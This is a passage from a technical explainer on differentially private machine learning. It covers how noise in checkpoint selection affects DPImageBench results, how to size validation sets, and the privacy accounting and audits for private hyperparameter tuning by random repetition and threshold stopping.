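| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| EuroSAT | 2,000 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| CelebA | 17,706 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Camelyon | 32,898 | 0.04 | 2.3 | 0.004 | 2.6 |

Averaged over the seven datasets, the most the noise can explain is about 0.29 points at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.03 at $\varepsilon = 10$. If noise were the main cause, the drop should have nearly vanished when the noise fell tenfold. It went from 1.33 to 1.12. (Averaging the accuracies in the results tables directly gives about 1.5 and 1.0, which differs a little from the published averages but leads to the same conclusion.)

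Even that small decline may be due to chance. Individual changes in accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the 91 results are independent, each average has a standard error of more than 0.2 points, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3, which is larger than the 0.21-point decline. Gong and colleagues attribute the decline to better synthetic images at higher $\varepsilon$, which may be right, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

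**Removed test-set bias.** A large part of the drop reflects bias in the baseline, which tends to be too high because it is the best of many scores on the test set. On 10,000 test images, the score of a classifier with 70% true accuracy has a standard error of 0.46 points. If the checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be too high by an average of about 1.0 point with 50 checkpoints and 1.3 points with 200. The true bias is smaller because the errors overlap, but it could easily be several tenths of a point. Noisy SenV removes this bias, as would any other rule that doesn't look at the test set, so this part of the drop should not be attributed to privacy.

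Sampling error in a finite validation set can also make selection pick the worse checkpoint, even without privacy noise. Suppose that exactly one of two checkpoints is right on each of 200 out of 5,000 validation images, and that they agree on the rest. Sampling error alone gives the difference between their counts of correct predictions a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the privacy noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2, which raises the total to 14.3 and makes the comparison only about 1% less precise. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the total rises to 17.3.

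Camelyon has by far the largest validation set and the largest drop at $\varepsilon = 10$. Noise can explain almost none of the drop. Lucky test scores can't explain much of it either, because with 34,904 test images the best of 50 equally good checkpoints would score at most about half a point too high. The drop probably occurs because the validation and test images come from different places. The benchmark's set sizes match a standard split of Camelyon in which the test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. The checkpoint that does best on images from familiar hospitals may not do best on images from a new one, a problem that selecting on the test set hides.

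**Variation between runs.** Some accuracies were higher with private selection than with test-set selection. DP-LoRA, which fine-tunes a small part of a generator trained on public images, scored 76.6% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$ with test-set selection and 82.2% with Noisy SenV. If both rules had chosen from the same checkpoints, private selection could at best have matched test-set selection, which picks the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy. About a fifth of the 182 comparisons in the two tables show a rise, so the classifiers under the two rules probably came from separate training runs.

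Other results in the benchmark also suggest that accuracy varies by several points from run to run. On FashionMNIST with Noisy SenV, the method DP-MERF reached 70.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but only 62.2% at $\varepsilon = 1$, and DP-Kernel reached 71.2% and 68.4%. The smaller $\varepsilon$ adds more noise to both training and selection, which shouldn't make a classifier better. The two methods were the best in the benchmark at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where they differed by 0.6 points. Selection noise alone could lower accuracy there by up to 1.4 points with 50 checkpoints.

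Gong and colleagues don't report a comparison that isolates the accuracy lost to noise in checkpoint selection. They could train each classifier once, score its checkpoints on the validation set, and compare the checkpoint picked exactly with one picked with noise. Repeating the noisy choice a thousand times on the same scores would take seconds and give the average loss. They also don't report accuracies for a fixed epoch. If the last checkpoint is usually about as good as the chosen one, a developer could skip validation, avoid its privacy cost, and train on the validation images as well.

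These sources of variation matter when the benchmark's figures serve as a baseline for new methods. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FETA-Pro and compares it with seven earlier ones, whose accuracies are the same as in DPImageBench's Noisy SenV results. At $\varepsilon = 10$, FETA-Pro beats the best of them, DP-FETA, by 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.8 on FashionMNIST, but two runs of the same method can differ by more than that. The gain on Camelyon at $\varepsilon = 1$ is larger, 6.7 points (from 77.3% to 84.0%), but DP-FETA's own accuracy changed by more than that with the selection rule and the run, since it scored 84.6% in DPImageBench with test-set selection. The two papers also list different splits of Camelyon, with 34,904 test images in one and 85,054 in the other, even though the baseline accuracies are identical. If both descriptions are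 right, the 77.3% and the 84.0% come from different test images.

### How large the validation set should be

Turning the noise bound around gives a minimum size. To keep the loss from noise within a fraction $\alpha$ of accuracy, with probability $1 - \beta$, the validation set needs

$$n \ge \frac{2 \ln(k/\beta)}{\varepsilon \alpha}$$

images. For the hospital's 20 checkpoints at $\varepsilon = 1$, a limit of half a point ($\alpha = 0.005$) takes about 2,400 X-rays, so its 5,000 are ample. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it would take 24,000.

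Sampling error usually demands more. Let $p$ be the share of patients on whom two checkpoints disagree. A checkpoint that is truly worse by $\alpha$ matches or beats the best one on the validation set with probability at most about $e^{-n\alpha^2/2p}$. Allowing for $k$ checkpoints gives

$$n \ge \frac{2p \ln(k/\beta)}{\alpha^2}.$$

With $p = 0.04$, the same half-point limit requires about 19,000 X-rays, eight times as many as the noise requires at $\varepsilon = 1$. The noise requirement is $\alpha/(\varepsilon p)$ times the other, so it is the larger of the two only if $\varepsilon$ is below $\alpha/p$, which is 0.125 here.

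The hospital can't have 19,000 validation X-rays without giving up a good deal of training data. It has 60,000 in all and keeps 5,000 for the test set. This table shows how far short of the best checkpoint its choice could fall, in percentage points with 95% confidence, if only one source of error were present:

| Validation X-rays | Training X-rays | Sampling error | Noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
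|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 52,500 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 45,000 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 | 35,000 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Doubling the validation set halves the effect of the noise but divides the sampling error only by $\sqrt{2}$, so as the set grows, the noise quickly becomes small relative to the sampling error.

The effect of losing training data is harder to determine, but DPImageBench allows a rough estimate. With Noisy SenV, accuracy averaged about 56% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 63% at $\varepsilon = 10$, a gain of 7.6 points before rounding. Chen and colleagues split records using the rule of thumb that the effect of training noise depends on $\varepsilon$ times the number of records. By that rule, training on 45,000 X-rays instead of 50,000 at $\varepsilon = 1$ is like training on all 50,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.9$. If accuracy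 rises linearly with the logarithm of $\varepsilon$, this reduces accuracy by about 0.35 points, and training on 35,000 reduces it by about 1.2.

At $\varepsilon = 1$, doubling the validation set to 10,000 would lower the two limits in the table by about 0.4 points in total and reduce accuracy by about 0.35 points. The hospital would reach those limits only with bad luck, but it would lose the accuracy from training on fewer images every time, so it should probably stay at 5,000. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limits fall by 1.5 points, and doubling looks worthwhile. This calculation is crude because the slope comes from an average over image generators, not X-ray classifiers. But it supports the benchmark's practice of holding back 8% to 11% of the non-test images for validation, at least at the values of $\varepsilon$ that it mostly uses.

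Some ways of reducing the noise are easier than enlarging the validation set. If $\varepsilon_v$ is below $\varepsilon_t$, the hospital can raise it to match, though this weakens the privacy guarantee for the validation patients. Comparing fewer checkpoints helps much less, since going from 20 to 5 lowers the noise bound by only 23%.

Setting aside many images for checkpoint selection can leave too few for testing. *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for fine-tuning public image generators and follows DPImageBench's evaluation framework. One of its datasets, a set of retinal scans, has 10,832 validation images but only 1,000 test images. With 50 checkpoints and $\varepsilon = 1$, selection noise on that many validation images could lower accuracy by at most 0.13 points. But an accuracy of about 45% on 1,000 test images has a standard error of 1.6 points. With one of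 the public generators, the method scored 44.6% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 46.2% at $\varepsilon = 10$, and the test set is too small to show whether that difference is real. Moving a few thousand scans from validation to testing would have made the results more precise with almost no effect on the selection.

All of these sizes assume one image per person. Gong (2026) brings this line of work together in the dissertation *Towards High Quality DP Image Synthesis* and notes that its guarantees are mainly per image, not per person. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, or about 20 each. To protect a whole person, a developer could cap each celebrity at 20 validation images and make the noise 20 times as large. With 50 checkpoints at $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest accuracy loss the noise could cause on CelebA's 17,706 validation images would rise from 0.08 to 1.6 percentage points.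 The effect of the noise would then depend on the number of people in the validation set, which is only about 890.

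## Choosing among separate training runs

Suppose the hospital now tunes the learning rate by training ten models, each with a different rate and $\varepsilon_t = 1$, and picking one by report noisy max on the validation set. As in the earlier pipeline with ten runs, the noise protects the validation patients but leaves the training patients with a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. Somewhat larger noise wouldn't fix this, because there is no useful limit on how much one training patient's data can change a model's score.

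Enormous noise would make the choice completely random, which would be private. If the hospital picks one of ten 1-DP models at random, the probability of any outcome is the average of its probabilities under the ten training runs. Alice can change each of these by a factor of at most $e$, so she can change the average by at most the same factor. But the hospital would do no better than if it trained once with a random learning rate. Liu and Talwar start from this procedure and ask how to repeat it until it gives a good result, without increasing the privacy loss with every repetition.

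### A fixed number of runs

Repeating training a fixed number of times and releasing the best run doesn't, in general, give a smaller total $\varepsilon$ than adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each run. Papernot and Steinke prove that for every $\varepsilon$ there is an $\varepsilon$-DP procedure such that releasing the best of $m$ runs is not $\varepsilon'$-DP for any $\varepsilon'$ below $m\varepsilon$. Their procedure returns only "good" or "poor". It returns "poor" with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ on one dataset and $1/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ on a neighbouring dataset. As in the earlier example with ten runs, the best of $m$ runs is poor only if all $m$ are. The probability of this differs between the two datasets by a factor of $e^{m\varepsilon}$, so the sum $m\varepsilon$ is exact in the worst case. Proving a lower total requires either further assumptions about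 the runs or a change to the hospital's procedure.

This example depends on an outcome that can be very rare. With 100 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance that all of them are poor is about $10^{-28}$ even on the first dataset, which is below any ordinary $\delta$. This is partly why the total $\varepsilon$ can grow with $\sqrt{m}$ instead of $m$ when a $\delta$ is allowed.

But Papernot and Steinke also give an example where the revealing outcome stays common. Suppose a run is poor with probability $e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%$ with Alice's data and $e^{-0.6} \approx 55\%$ without it, which makes a single run 1.56-DP. The best of ten runs is then poor 37% of the time with her data and 0.25% of the time without it. The ratio is $e^5$, and a small $\delta$ cannot account for an event that happens 37% of the time.

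### A random number of runs

The remedy is random repetition:

1. Draw. The hospital draws the number of runs $K$ from a fixed probability distribution, without looking at any data.
2. Train. It repeats the following $K$ times: pick a setting at random from a list, train a model with it privately, and score the model.
3. Release. It releases the best model, along with its setting if it likes, and keeps everything else secret, including $K$.

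In Liu and Talwar's version, the hospital tosses a biased coin after each run and stops with probability $\gamma$. $K$ then has a geometric distribution with mean $1/\gamma$. If every run is $\varepsilon$-DP, the whole procedure is $3\varepsilon$-DP, whether the average is ten runs or ten thousand. Papernot and Steinke lower this to $2\varepsilon$ by drawing $K$ from a logarithmic distribution:

$$\Pr[K = k] = \frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{k \log(1/\gamma)}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

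In the earlier example, each run had a 0.5 probability of producing a poor model with Alice in the data and 0.18 without her. If $K$ follows a logarithmic distribution with mean ten, the released model is poor 18% of the time with her and 5.5% without her, a factor of only 3.4 instead of $e^{10}$. The factor is smaller because the hospital may have stopped after one or two runs, so a poor model no longer implies that ten runs in a row failed.

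The general proof is short for pure DP. Let $p(y)$ be the probability density of a single run producing result $y$, and let $F(y)$ be the chance that a run does worse than $y$. If $K = k$, any of the $k$ runs can be the winner and the other $k - 1$ must do worse, so the density of releasing $y$ is $k\,p(y)F(y)^{k-1}$. Averaging over $K$ gives

$$p(y) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[K F(y)^{K-1}\big].$$

Alice can change $p(y)$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the second factor is the price of repetition. For a fixed $k$ it is $kF(y)^{k-1}$, which she can change by as much as $e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$, for a total of $k\varepsilon$. For the logarithmic distribution, the $k$ in the denominator cancels and leaves a geometric series:

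$$\mathbb{E}\big[K F^{K-1}\big] = \frac{1-\gamma}{\log(1/\gamma)} \cdot \frac{1}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-F)}.$$

Here $1 - F$ is the chance that a single run beats $y$. Alice can change that chance, and therefore the whole expression, by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the total is $2\varepsilon$. For a geometric $K$, the same denominator is squared, which gives $3\varepsilon$.

The proof also depends on $K$ staying secret. If an observer learns that $K$ was 10, they know the output is the best of exactly ten runs, and the total goes back to $10\varepsilon$. Writing "we tried 37 configurations" in a paper is enough to reveal $K$, and so is publishing a bill for computing time. The hospital also can't redraw $K$ because it is disappointed to get $K = 1$, since $K$ would then no longer follow the distribution that the proof assumes.

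Each run must also use settings drawn at random from the list, regardless of earlier results. Many tuning programs instead use earlier results to choose the next settings. *DP-HyPO* (2023) extends random repetition to these adaptive searches, with its own privacy bounds.

### The Rényi version and a worked case

DP-SGD isn't $\varepsilon$-DP with $\delta = 0$, so the hospital needs a version of the result for Rényi differential privacy. Papernot and Steinke prove one for a family of distributions called the truncated negative binomial, which has two parameters, $\eta > -1$ and $0 < \gamma < 1$. For $\eta \ne 0$,

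$$\Pr[K = k] = \frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{\gamma^{-\eta} - 1} \prod_{\ell=0}^{k-1} \frac{\ell + \eta}{\ell + 1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{\eta(1-\gamma)}{\gamma(1-\gamma^{\eta})}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is the geometric distribution. At $\eta = 0$ the logarithmic distribution takes its place, with mean $\mathbb{E}[K] = (1/\gamma - 1)/\log(1/\gamma)$. The theorem says that if a single run, including the random choice of its setting, is both $(\alpha, r)$-RDP and $(\hat\alpha, \hat r)$-RDP, then random repetition is $(\alpha, r')$-RDP with

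$$r' = r + (1+\eta)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\hat\alpha}\right)\hat r + \frac{(1+\eta)\log(1/\gamma)}{\hat\alpha} + \frac{\log \mathbb{E}[K]}{\alpha - 1}.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\alpha$ is the Rényi order at which the hospital wants the final guarantee, and $r$ is the bound for one run at that order.
- $\hat\alpha$ is a second order, which the hospital can choose freely to make the total as small as possible, and $\hat r$ is the bound for one run at that order.
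- $\eta$ sets the shape of the distribution of $K$. A smaller $\eta$ costs less privacy but makes very small and very large values of $K$ more common.
- $\gamma$ sets how many runs there are. A smaller $\gamma$ means more.
- $\mathbb{E}[K]$ is the average number of runs.

The first term is the winning run's own privacy loss, and the other three are the additional privacy loss from repeating the training. As both orders go to infinity, the last two terms vanish and the first two sum to $(2+\eta)\varepsilon$, the pure-DP result.

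Suppose each run satisfies 0.1-zCDP, so that $r = 0.1\alpha$ at every order, and the hospital wants ten runs on average with $\eta = 0$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. An average of ten requires $\gamma \approx 0.0269$, so $\log(1/\gamma) \approx 3.61$. The best second order is $\hat\alpha = \sqrt{3.61/0.1} \approx 6.0$, and the best final order is $\alpha \approx 13.7$. The four terms are 1.37, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.18, which add up to 2.65. The simple conversion adds $\log(10^6)/(\alpha - 1) \approx 1.09$, for a total of $\varepsilon \approx 3.74$.

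A single run converts to $\varepsilon = 0.1 + 2\sqrt{0.1 \log 10^6} \approx 2.45$. Ten composed runs are 1-zCDP, because the $\rho$s add, and convert to $\varepsilon \approx 8.43$. Random repetition therefore raises $\varepsilon$ by about half compared with a single run, while plain composition more than triples it. The difference grows with the number of runs. For 100 runs, $\varepsilon$ is 4.32 with random repetition and 33.5 with plain composition.

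A hospital with a fixed total can use the same calculation to find how much noise each run needs. To keep the total at 2.45 with ten runs on average, each run has to be about 0.043-zCDP, which takes roughly 1.5 times as much noise as a single run at 0.1. With ten composed runs, each would need 3.2 times as much. These figures treat DP-SGD as plain Gaussian noise. Papernot and Steinke point out that zCDP doesn't describe DP-SGD well when it samples its batches at random, so a real calculation should use RDP bounds that account for the sampling.

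### How many runs the hospital really gets

When $K$ follows a logarithmic distribution with mean ten, the number of runs varies widely. The hospital does only one run 27% of the time and at most four runs more than half the time, but it does more than 30 runs about 8% of the time. Papernot and Steinke found that frequent very small values of $K$ were an obstacle in their own experiments.

They therefore also analyse a Poisson distribution, under which $K$ is usually close to its mean. The theorem for this case needs an ordinary $(\hat\varepsilon, \hat\delta)$ guarantee for a single run as well as a Rényi bound, and it gives no fixed multiple for pure DP. The next table compares the options for an average of ten runs in the same 0.1-zCDP case. The last column gives the chance that the hospital tries the only good setting out of ten. The Poisson row is for a run that is exactly a Gaussian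 mechanism, meaning that its output is a value plus Gaussian noise.

| How the hospital sets $K$ | Total for $\varepsilon$-DP runs | Total $\varepsilon$ for 0.1-zCDP runs | Chance of only one run | Chance of trying the good setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta = -0.5$ | $1.5\varepsilon$ | 3.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Logarithmic ($\eta = 0$) | $2\varepsilon$ | 3.74 | 27% | 42% |
| Poisson | No fixed multiple | 4.09 | 0.05% | 63% |
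| Geometric ($\eta = 1$) | $3\varepsilon$ | 4.36 | 10% | 53% |
| Each setting exactly once | $10\varepsilon$ | 8.43 | 0% | 100% |

The first row is below $2\varepsilon$, although Liu and Talwar proved that a factor of two is unavoidable even in simple settings. Presumably their result applies only to methods that reliably find a good candidate, and a method that stops after one run more than half the time does not.

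The Poisson distribution beats the geometric one here on both privacy loss and reliability. It also did best when Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of a small network on MNIST between 0.025 and 1. They repeated the search 500 times and plotted average accuracy against the total $\varepsilon$. In their theoretical comparison, however, $\eta = 0.5$ was better for a hospital that wants a very good result and can accept a total $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.

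Greater reliability also takes more computing time. For a 90% chance of trying the one good setting out of ten, a Poisson $K$ needs a mean of 23 runs and a total $\varepsilon$ of about 6.0, and a geometric $K$ needs a mean of 81 runs and a total $\varepsilon$ of 5.25. A logarithmic $K$ would need more than 400 million runs on average. A hospital with one good setting among ten can therefore save privacy by random repetition, but only by training many more models than the ten a plain search would take. If several settings are nearly as good as the best, as often happens with learning rates, far fewer runs are enough.

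The hospital can at least rule out a very long search. Papernot and Steinke show how to cap $K$ with a small increase in $\varepsilon$ and none in $\delta$. In the logarithmic case with mean ten, a cap of 100 runs adds about 0.07 to $\varepsilon$, and a cap of 200 adds about 0.004.

### Scoring the runs

Random repetition requires a score for every model. If the hospital computes the scores on the validation set, it still needs to add noise to them to protect the validation patients, no matter how it draws $K$.

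The hospital can add Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon_v$ to each model's number of correct answers and release the model with the highest noisy count. For the validation patients, this is report noisy max, so their privacy loss is at most $\varepsilon_v$ for any $K$. For the training patients, each run now consists of training a model and attaching a noisy score to it, which is still $\varepsilon_t$-DP. Random repetition therefore limits their privacy loss to $2\varepsilon_t$ if $K$ is drawn from a logarithmic distribution. Because the two guarantees cover different groups of patients, the whole pipeline is $\max(2\varepsilon_t, \varepsilon_v)$-DP.

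A random $K$ also reduces the privacy loss from publishing the winner's noisy count. With 20 fixed checkpoints, publishing that count could raise the loss back to $20\varepsilon_v$. Here the count is part of each run's output, and each run is $\varepsilon_v$-DP for the validation patients, so the theorem limits their total privacy loss to $2\varepsilon_v$.

If the hospital scores the models on the training set instead, the training patients' privacy loss from each run is $\varepsilon_t$ plus the loss from a noisy score, and repetition then doubles both terms.

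### When plain composition is cheaper

Composition has some advantages that the totals don't show. The hospital can try every setting on its list, publish all the models, and say how many there were. *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to compare composition with Liu and Talwar's method in practice, and composition did surprisingly well.

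For DP-SGD with $\sigma = 4$, batches of 250 and 10,000 steps, Liu and Talwar's method raised $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 4.8 with 5,000 training records and 7.3 with 950,000, even when it was set to do only one run. Extra runs added much less. Going from one run to an average of 1,000 raised the total $\varepsilon$ from 33 to 39 with 5,000 records, and from 0.49 to 0.69 with 950,000. With the same $\varepsilon$ that the method used for one run, ordinary composition by the moments accountant allowed 14 runs with 5,000 records and 175 with 100,000.

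The initial jump is larger than a factor of three because Liu and Talwar's theorem also increases $\delta$. If a single run is $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$-DP, the final $\delta$ is at least about $46\sqrt{2\delta_1}$. A final $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$ therefore requires a $\delta_1$ of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. At that $\delta_1$, the same training run has a much larger $\varepsilon_1$, which the theorem then triples.

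The Rényi theorem removes most of this penalty, so the figures of 14 and 175 are out of date. In the 0.1-zCDP case, $\varepsilon$ is 3.52 for two composed runs and 4.37 for three, compared with 3.74 for random repetition with a mean of ten runs. For a short list, composition is still a sensible choice. If one setting out of four is good, composing four runs tries them all and gives $\varepsilon = 5.10$. Random repetition with a geometric $K$ needs 27 runs on average for a 90% chance of trying the good setting, and gives $\varepsilon = 4.81$. Few hospitals would train nearly seven times as many models to reduce $\varepsilon$ by about 0.3.

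Mohapatra and colleagues also looked for ways to shorten the list. For DP-SGD, they found that the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the clipping limit, so a developer who knows neither has to search a large grid of pairs. DPAdam, a private version of the popular Adam optimizer, adjusts its step sizes during training and worked well with Adam's usual default settings. That left only the clipping limit to tune, with 4 candidates instead of 40. The best accuracies of the two methods were very similar, but the totals for logistic regression, at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, were not:

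| Dataset | DP-SGD, 40 candidates | DPAdam, 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.01 | 1.91 |
| ENRON | 30.86 | 12.80 |
| Gisette | 26.40 | 10.76 |
| MNIST | 3.01 | 1.14 |

Part of this gap comes from the older accounting, since the DP-SGD column uses Liu and Talwar's theorem and the DPAdam column uses composition. Neither column includes the privacy loss for the validation data. Mohapatra and colleagues say that validation accuracy must also be measured privately, but they add no noise to it because they consider this privacy loss small compared with that of training.

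### Tighter accounting

A Rényi bound loses some precision when the hospital converts it to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Koskela and colleagues avoid the conversion by working with the privacy profile, which is the smallest $\delta$ that a procedure satisfies at each value of $\varepsilon$. If a single run has the profile $\delta(\cdot)$, then random repetition with a truncated negative binomial $K$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta')$-DP with

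$$\delta' = \mathbb{E}[K] \cdot \delta(\hat\varepsilon), \qquad \hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon - (\eta+1)\log\left(e^{\varepsilon_1} + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\delta(\varepsilon_1)\right),$$

where the hospital can choose any $\varepsilon_1 \ge 0$. For pure DP this again gives $(2+\eta)\varepsilon$. In a DP-SGD set-up taken from a high-accuracy image experiment, the bound allowed about three times as many candidates as the Rényi theorem for the same total.

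The method also works for private procedures that have only an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee and no Rényi one. Koskela and colleagues explain how to tune settings that affect privacy, such as the noise level $\sigma$. Random repetition assumes that every setting on the list meets the same privacy guarantee, so they adjust the length of training for each setting to meet it. In one example with a sampling rate of 1%, runs with $\sigma = 2$, 3 and 4 could last about 4,000, 10,000 and 18,000 steps. They also let $K$ follow a binomial distribution, which keeps $K$ even closer to its mean than the Poisson does but gives a slightly weaker privacy guarantee.

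Xiang and colleagues made a further improvement in the version of their study presented at NDSS 2026, a security conference. To check whether the general theorem's bound could be tightened, they first constructed a 1-DP procedure with three possible results. The best result is up to $e$ times as likely on one dataset, and a rare second-best result is $e$ times as likely on its neighbour. The second-best result is selected only if it occurs and the best one doesn't, so the two differences reinforce each other. With a geometric $K$ of mean 1,000, the total privacy loss was 2.96, just below the theorem's bound of 3. This rules out a better general theorem, but a better theorem specific to DP-SGD is still possible.

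Their bound uses Gaussian differential privacy, which describes a run by the number $\mu$. Let $G_\mu(a) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-a) - \mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the lowest false-negative rate that an attacker with false-positive rate $a$ can reach against such a run. Let $\omega(x) = \mathbb{E}[K x^{K-1}]$, the same price of repetition as in the proof for pure DP. Then

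$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon + \max_{0 \le a \le 1} \log \frac{\omega(1-a)}{\omega(G_\mu(a))},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the value for a single run at $\delta/\mathbb{E}[K]$. The formula works for any distribution of $K$. It improves on the earlier bounds because it uses the whole curve of error rates, and Gaussian noise hides a patient better at most points on that curve than a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ would suggest.

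All of these methods apply to the 0.1-zCDP case if the run is exactly a Gaussian mechanism, with $\mu = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. The totals at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, with a logarithmic $K$ in the middle column, are:

| Accounting method | One run | Random repetition, mean ten | Ten composed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, simple conversion | 2.45 | 3.74 | 8.43 |
| Rényi, tighter conversion | 2.14 | 3.45 | 7.77 |
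| Privacy profile | 1.99 | 3.15 | 7.28 |
| Xiang and colleagues' bound | 1.99 | 2.82 | 7.28 |

The training is identical in every row, so a hospital that compares a tuned model with an untuned one should use the same accounting method for both. Otherwise, part of the difference in reported privacy loss will come from the accounting method.

For DP-SGD with random batches, Xiang and colleagues replace the true curve of error rates with a Gaussian one, which is accurate only when the number of steps is large. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of steps. Thousands of steps should be enough for a good estimate, but it is not a strict upper limit. With full batches, the Gaussian curve is exact.

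Xiang and colleagues used their tighter bound to try more settings. With about the same total $\varepsilon$, it allowed an average of 144 runs, compared with 21 under the older bound. Test accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points across four image datasets and three privacy levels. They describe this improvement as free because the privacy loss is about the same, but the search needs more computing time, with about seven times as many training runs.

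### What the audits measured

Xiang and colleagues attacked random repetition to complement the upper bounds on its leakage with a lower bound. In each round of their audit, a trainer tosses a coin to decide whether to include one target record, runs the entire tuning procedure, and gives the winning model to an attacker. The attacker, who also sees every noisy gradient from the winning run, guesses whether the record was included. The attacker's error rates over 2,000 rounds give a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. The number of training runs, $K$, follows a logarithmic distribution with a mean of about 21.

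They tried three settings of increasing strength:

- **Normal training and normal validation.** The other training records are 5,000 ordinary images, and the model with the lowest loss on an ordinary validation set wins.
- **Normal training and controlled validation.** The attacker also chooses the score, for example so that the model that best fits the target record wins.
- **Empty training and controlled validation.** There are no other training records at all, so nothing but the added noise hides the target.

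The results below are for the strongest target, an artificial record whose gradient always has the maximum length and points along one coordinate. The ranges cover different image datasets and two ways of guessing, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ throughout.

| Setting | One run at $\varepsilon = 1$ | One run at $\varepsilon = 2$ | One run at $\varepsilon = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, normal validation | 0.54–0.88 | 0.99–1.41 | 1.91–2.13 |
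| Normal training, controlled validation | 0.52–1.11 | 0.91–1.19 | 1.74–1.99 |
| Empty training, controlled validation | 1.17–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 | 4.28–4.68 |
| Upper bound from the Rényi theorem | 1.86 | 3.59 | 6.79 |

Many developers tune DP-SGD and then report the $\varepsilon$ of a single run. In the last setting, the measured leakage exceeded that $\varepsilon$ at all three levels. The single-run $\varepsilon$ is therefore not a valid privacy guarantee for a tuned model, even if it was trained with DP-SGD and only the winning model is released.

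Xiang and colleagues read the first setting as a sign that tuning adds little or no leakage in practice. This is weak evidence.

The attacks in that setting recovered only 0.54 out of a possible 1, less than the $\varepsilon$ of a single run, so they were too weak to show whether selection added any privacy loss. Controlling the score hardly helped the attacker. The score depends only on the released model, which the attacker already has, so it adds no information.

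Even the strongest attacks leave a gap below the proven bounds. Xiang and colleagues also simulated an idealised version of the game ten million times, reducing each training run to a single number with Gaussian noise. For full-batch runs at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a mean of 21 runs, the attack reached 1.17, their new bound was 1.55 and the Rényi bound was 1.86. At a mean of 1,000 runs, the three figures were 1.27, 2.54 and 3.09. In each case, the true privacy loss lies between the first two figures. They suspect that a carefully chosen score would leak more than the simple one they used, since changing the score changed how much the attack could extract, but nobody yet knows which score leaks the most. Until that is known, the hospital has to report the upper bound.

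## Stopping at the first run that is good enough

Random repetition leaves the number of runs to chance, so the hospital may keep training long after it has an excellent model. If it knows in advance that it needs 90% accuracy, perhaps because its current software reaches that, it can stop at the first model that gets there. Liu and Talwar showed how to do this privately. The total privacy loss is about $2\varepsilon$, compared with $3\varepsilon$ for their method without a target, and stopping at the target usually takes far fewer runs.

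### The threshold algorithm

On 5,000 validation X-rays, 90% means 4,500 correct answers. The hospital repeats four steps:

1. Train. It picks a setting at random from its list and trains a model with privacy parameter $\varepsilon_t$.
2. Score. It counts the model's correct answers on the validation set and adds fresh Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon_v$.
3. Stop if the model is good enough. If the noisy count is at least 4,500, it releases the model and stops.
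4. Perhaps give up. Otherwise, it stops with a small probability $\gamma$ and announces only that it found nothing. If it doesn't stop, it goes back to step 1.

It also gives up after a fixed maximum of $T$ runs. Everything except the final result stays secret, including the number of runs.

Ignore the maximum for a moment. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a single run produces the model $y$ with a passing score, and let $P$ be the probability that a run passes at all. The hospital reaches run $j+1$ with probability $((1-P)(1-\gamma))^j$. Adding up over all runs gives

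$$\Pr[\text{release } y] = \frac{p(y)}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)P}.$$

If each run is $\varepsilon$-DP, Alice can change the numerator and the denominator by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ each, so the total privacy loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. The same bound holds for the announcement that nothing passed. Capping the number of runs at $T$ adds a small $\varepsilon_0$, if $T$ is at least about $\ln(2/\varepsilon_0)/\gamma$. For the hospital, the bound is $2\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_0$ for training patients and $2\varepsilon_v + \varepsilon_0$ for validation patients. With $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_v = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the whole pipeline is 2.1-DP.

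The expected number of runs is at most the smaller of $1/P$ and $1/\gamma$. Suppose that one learning rate out of ten always reaches the target and the others never do. For a 90% chance of success, random repetition with a geometric number of runs needs 81 runs on average. The threshold algorithm with $\gamma = 1/81$ has the same chance of success but needs nine runs on average, because it stops when it finds the good setting.

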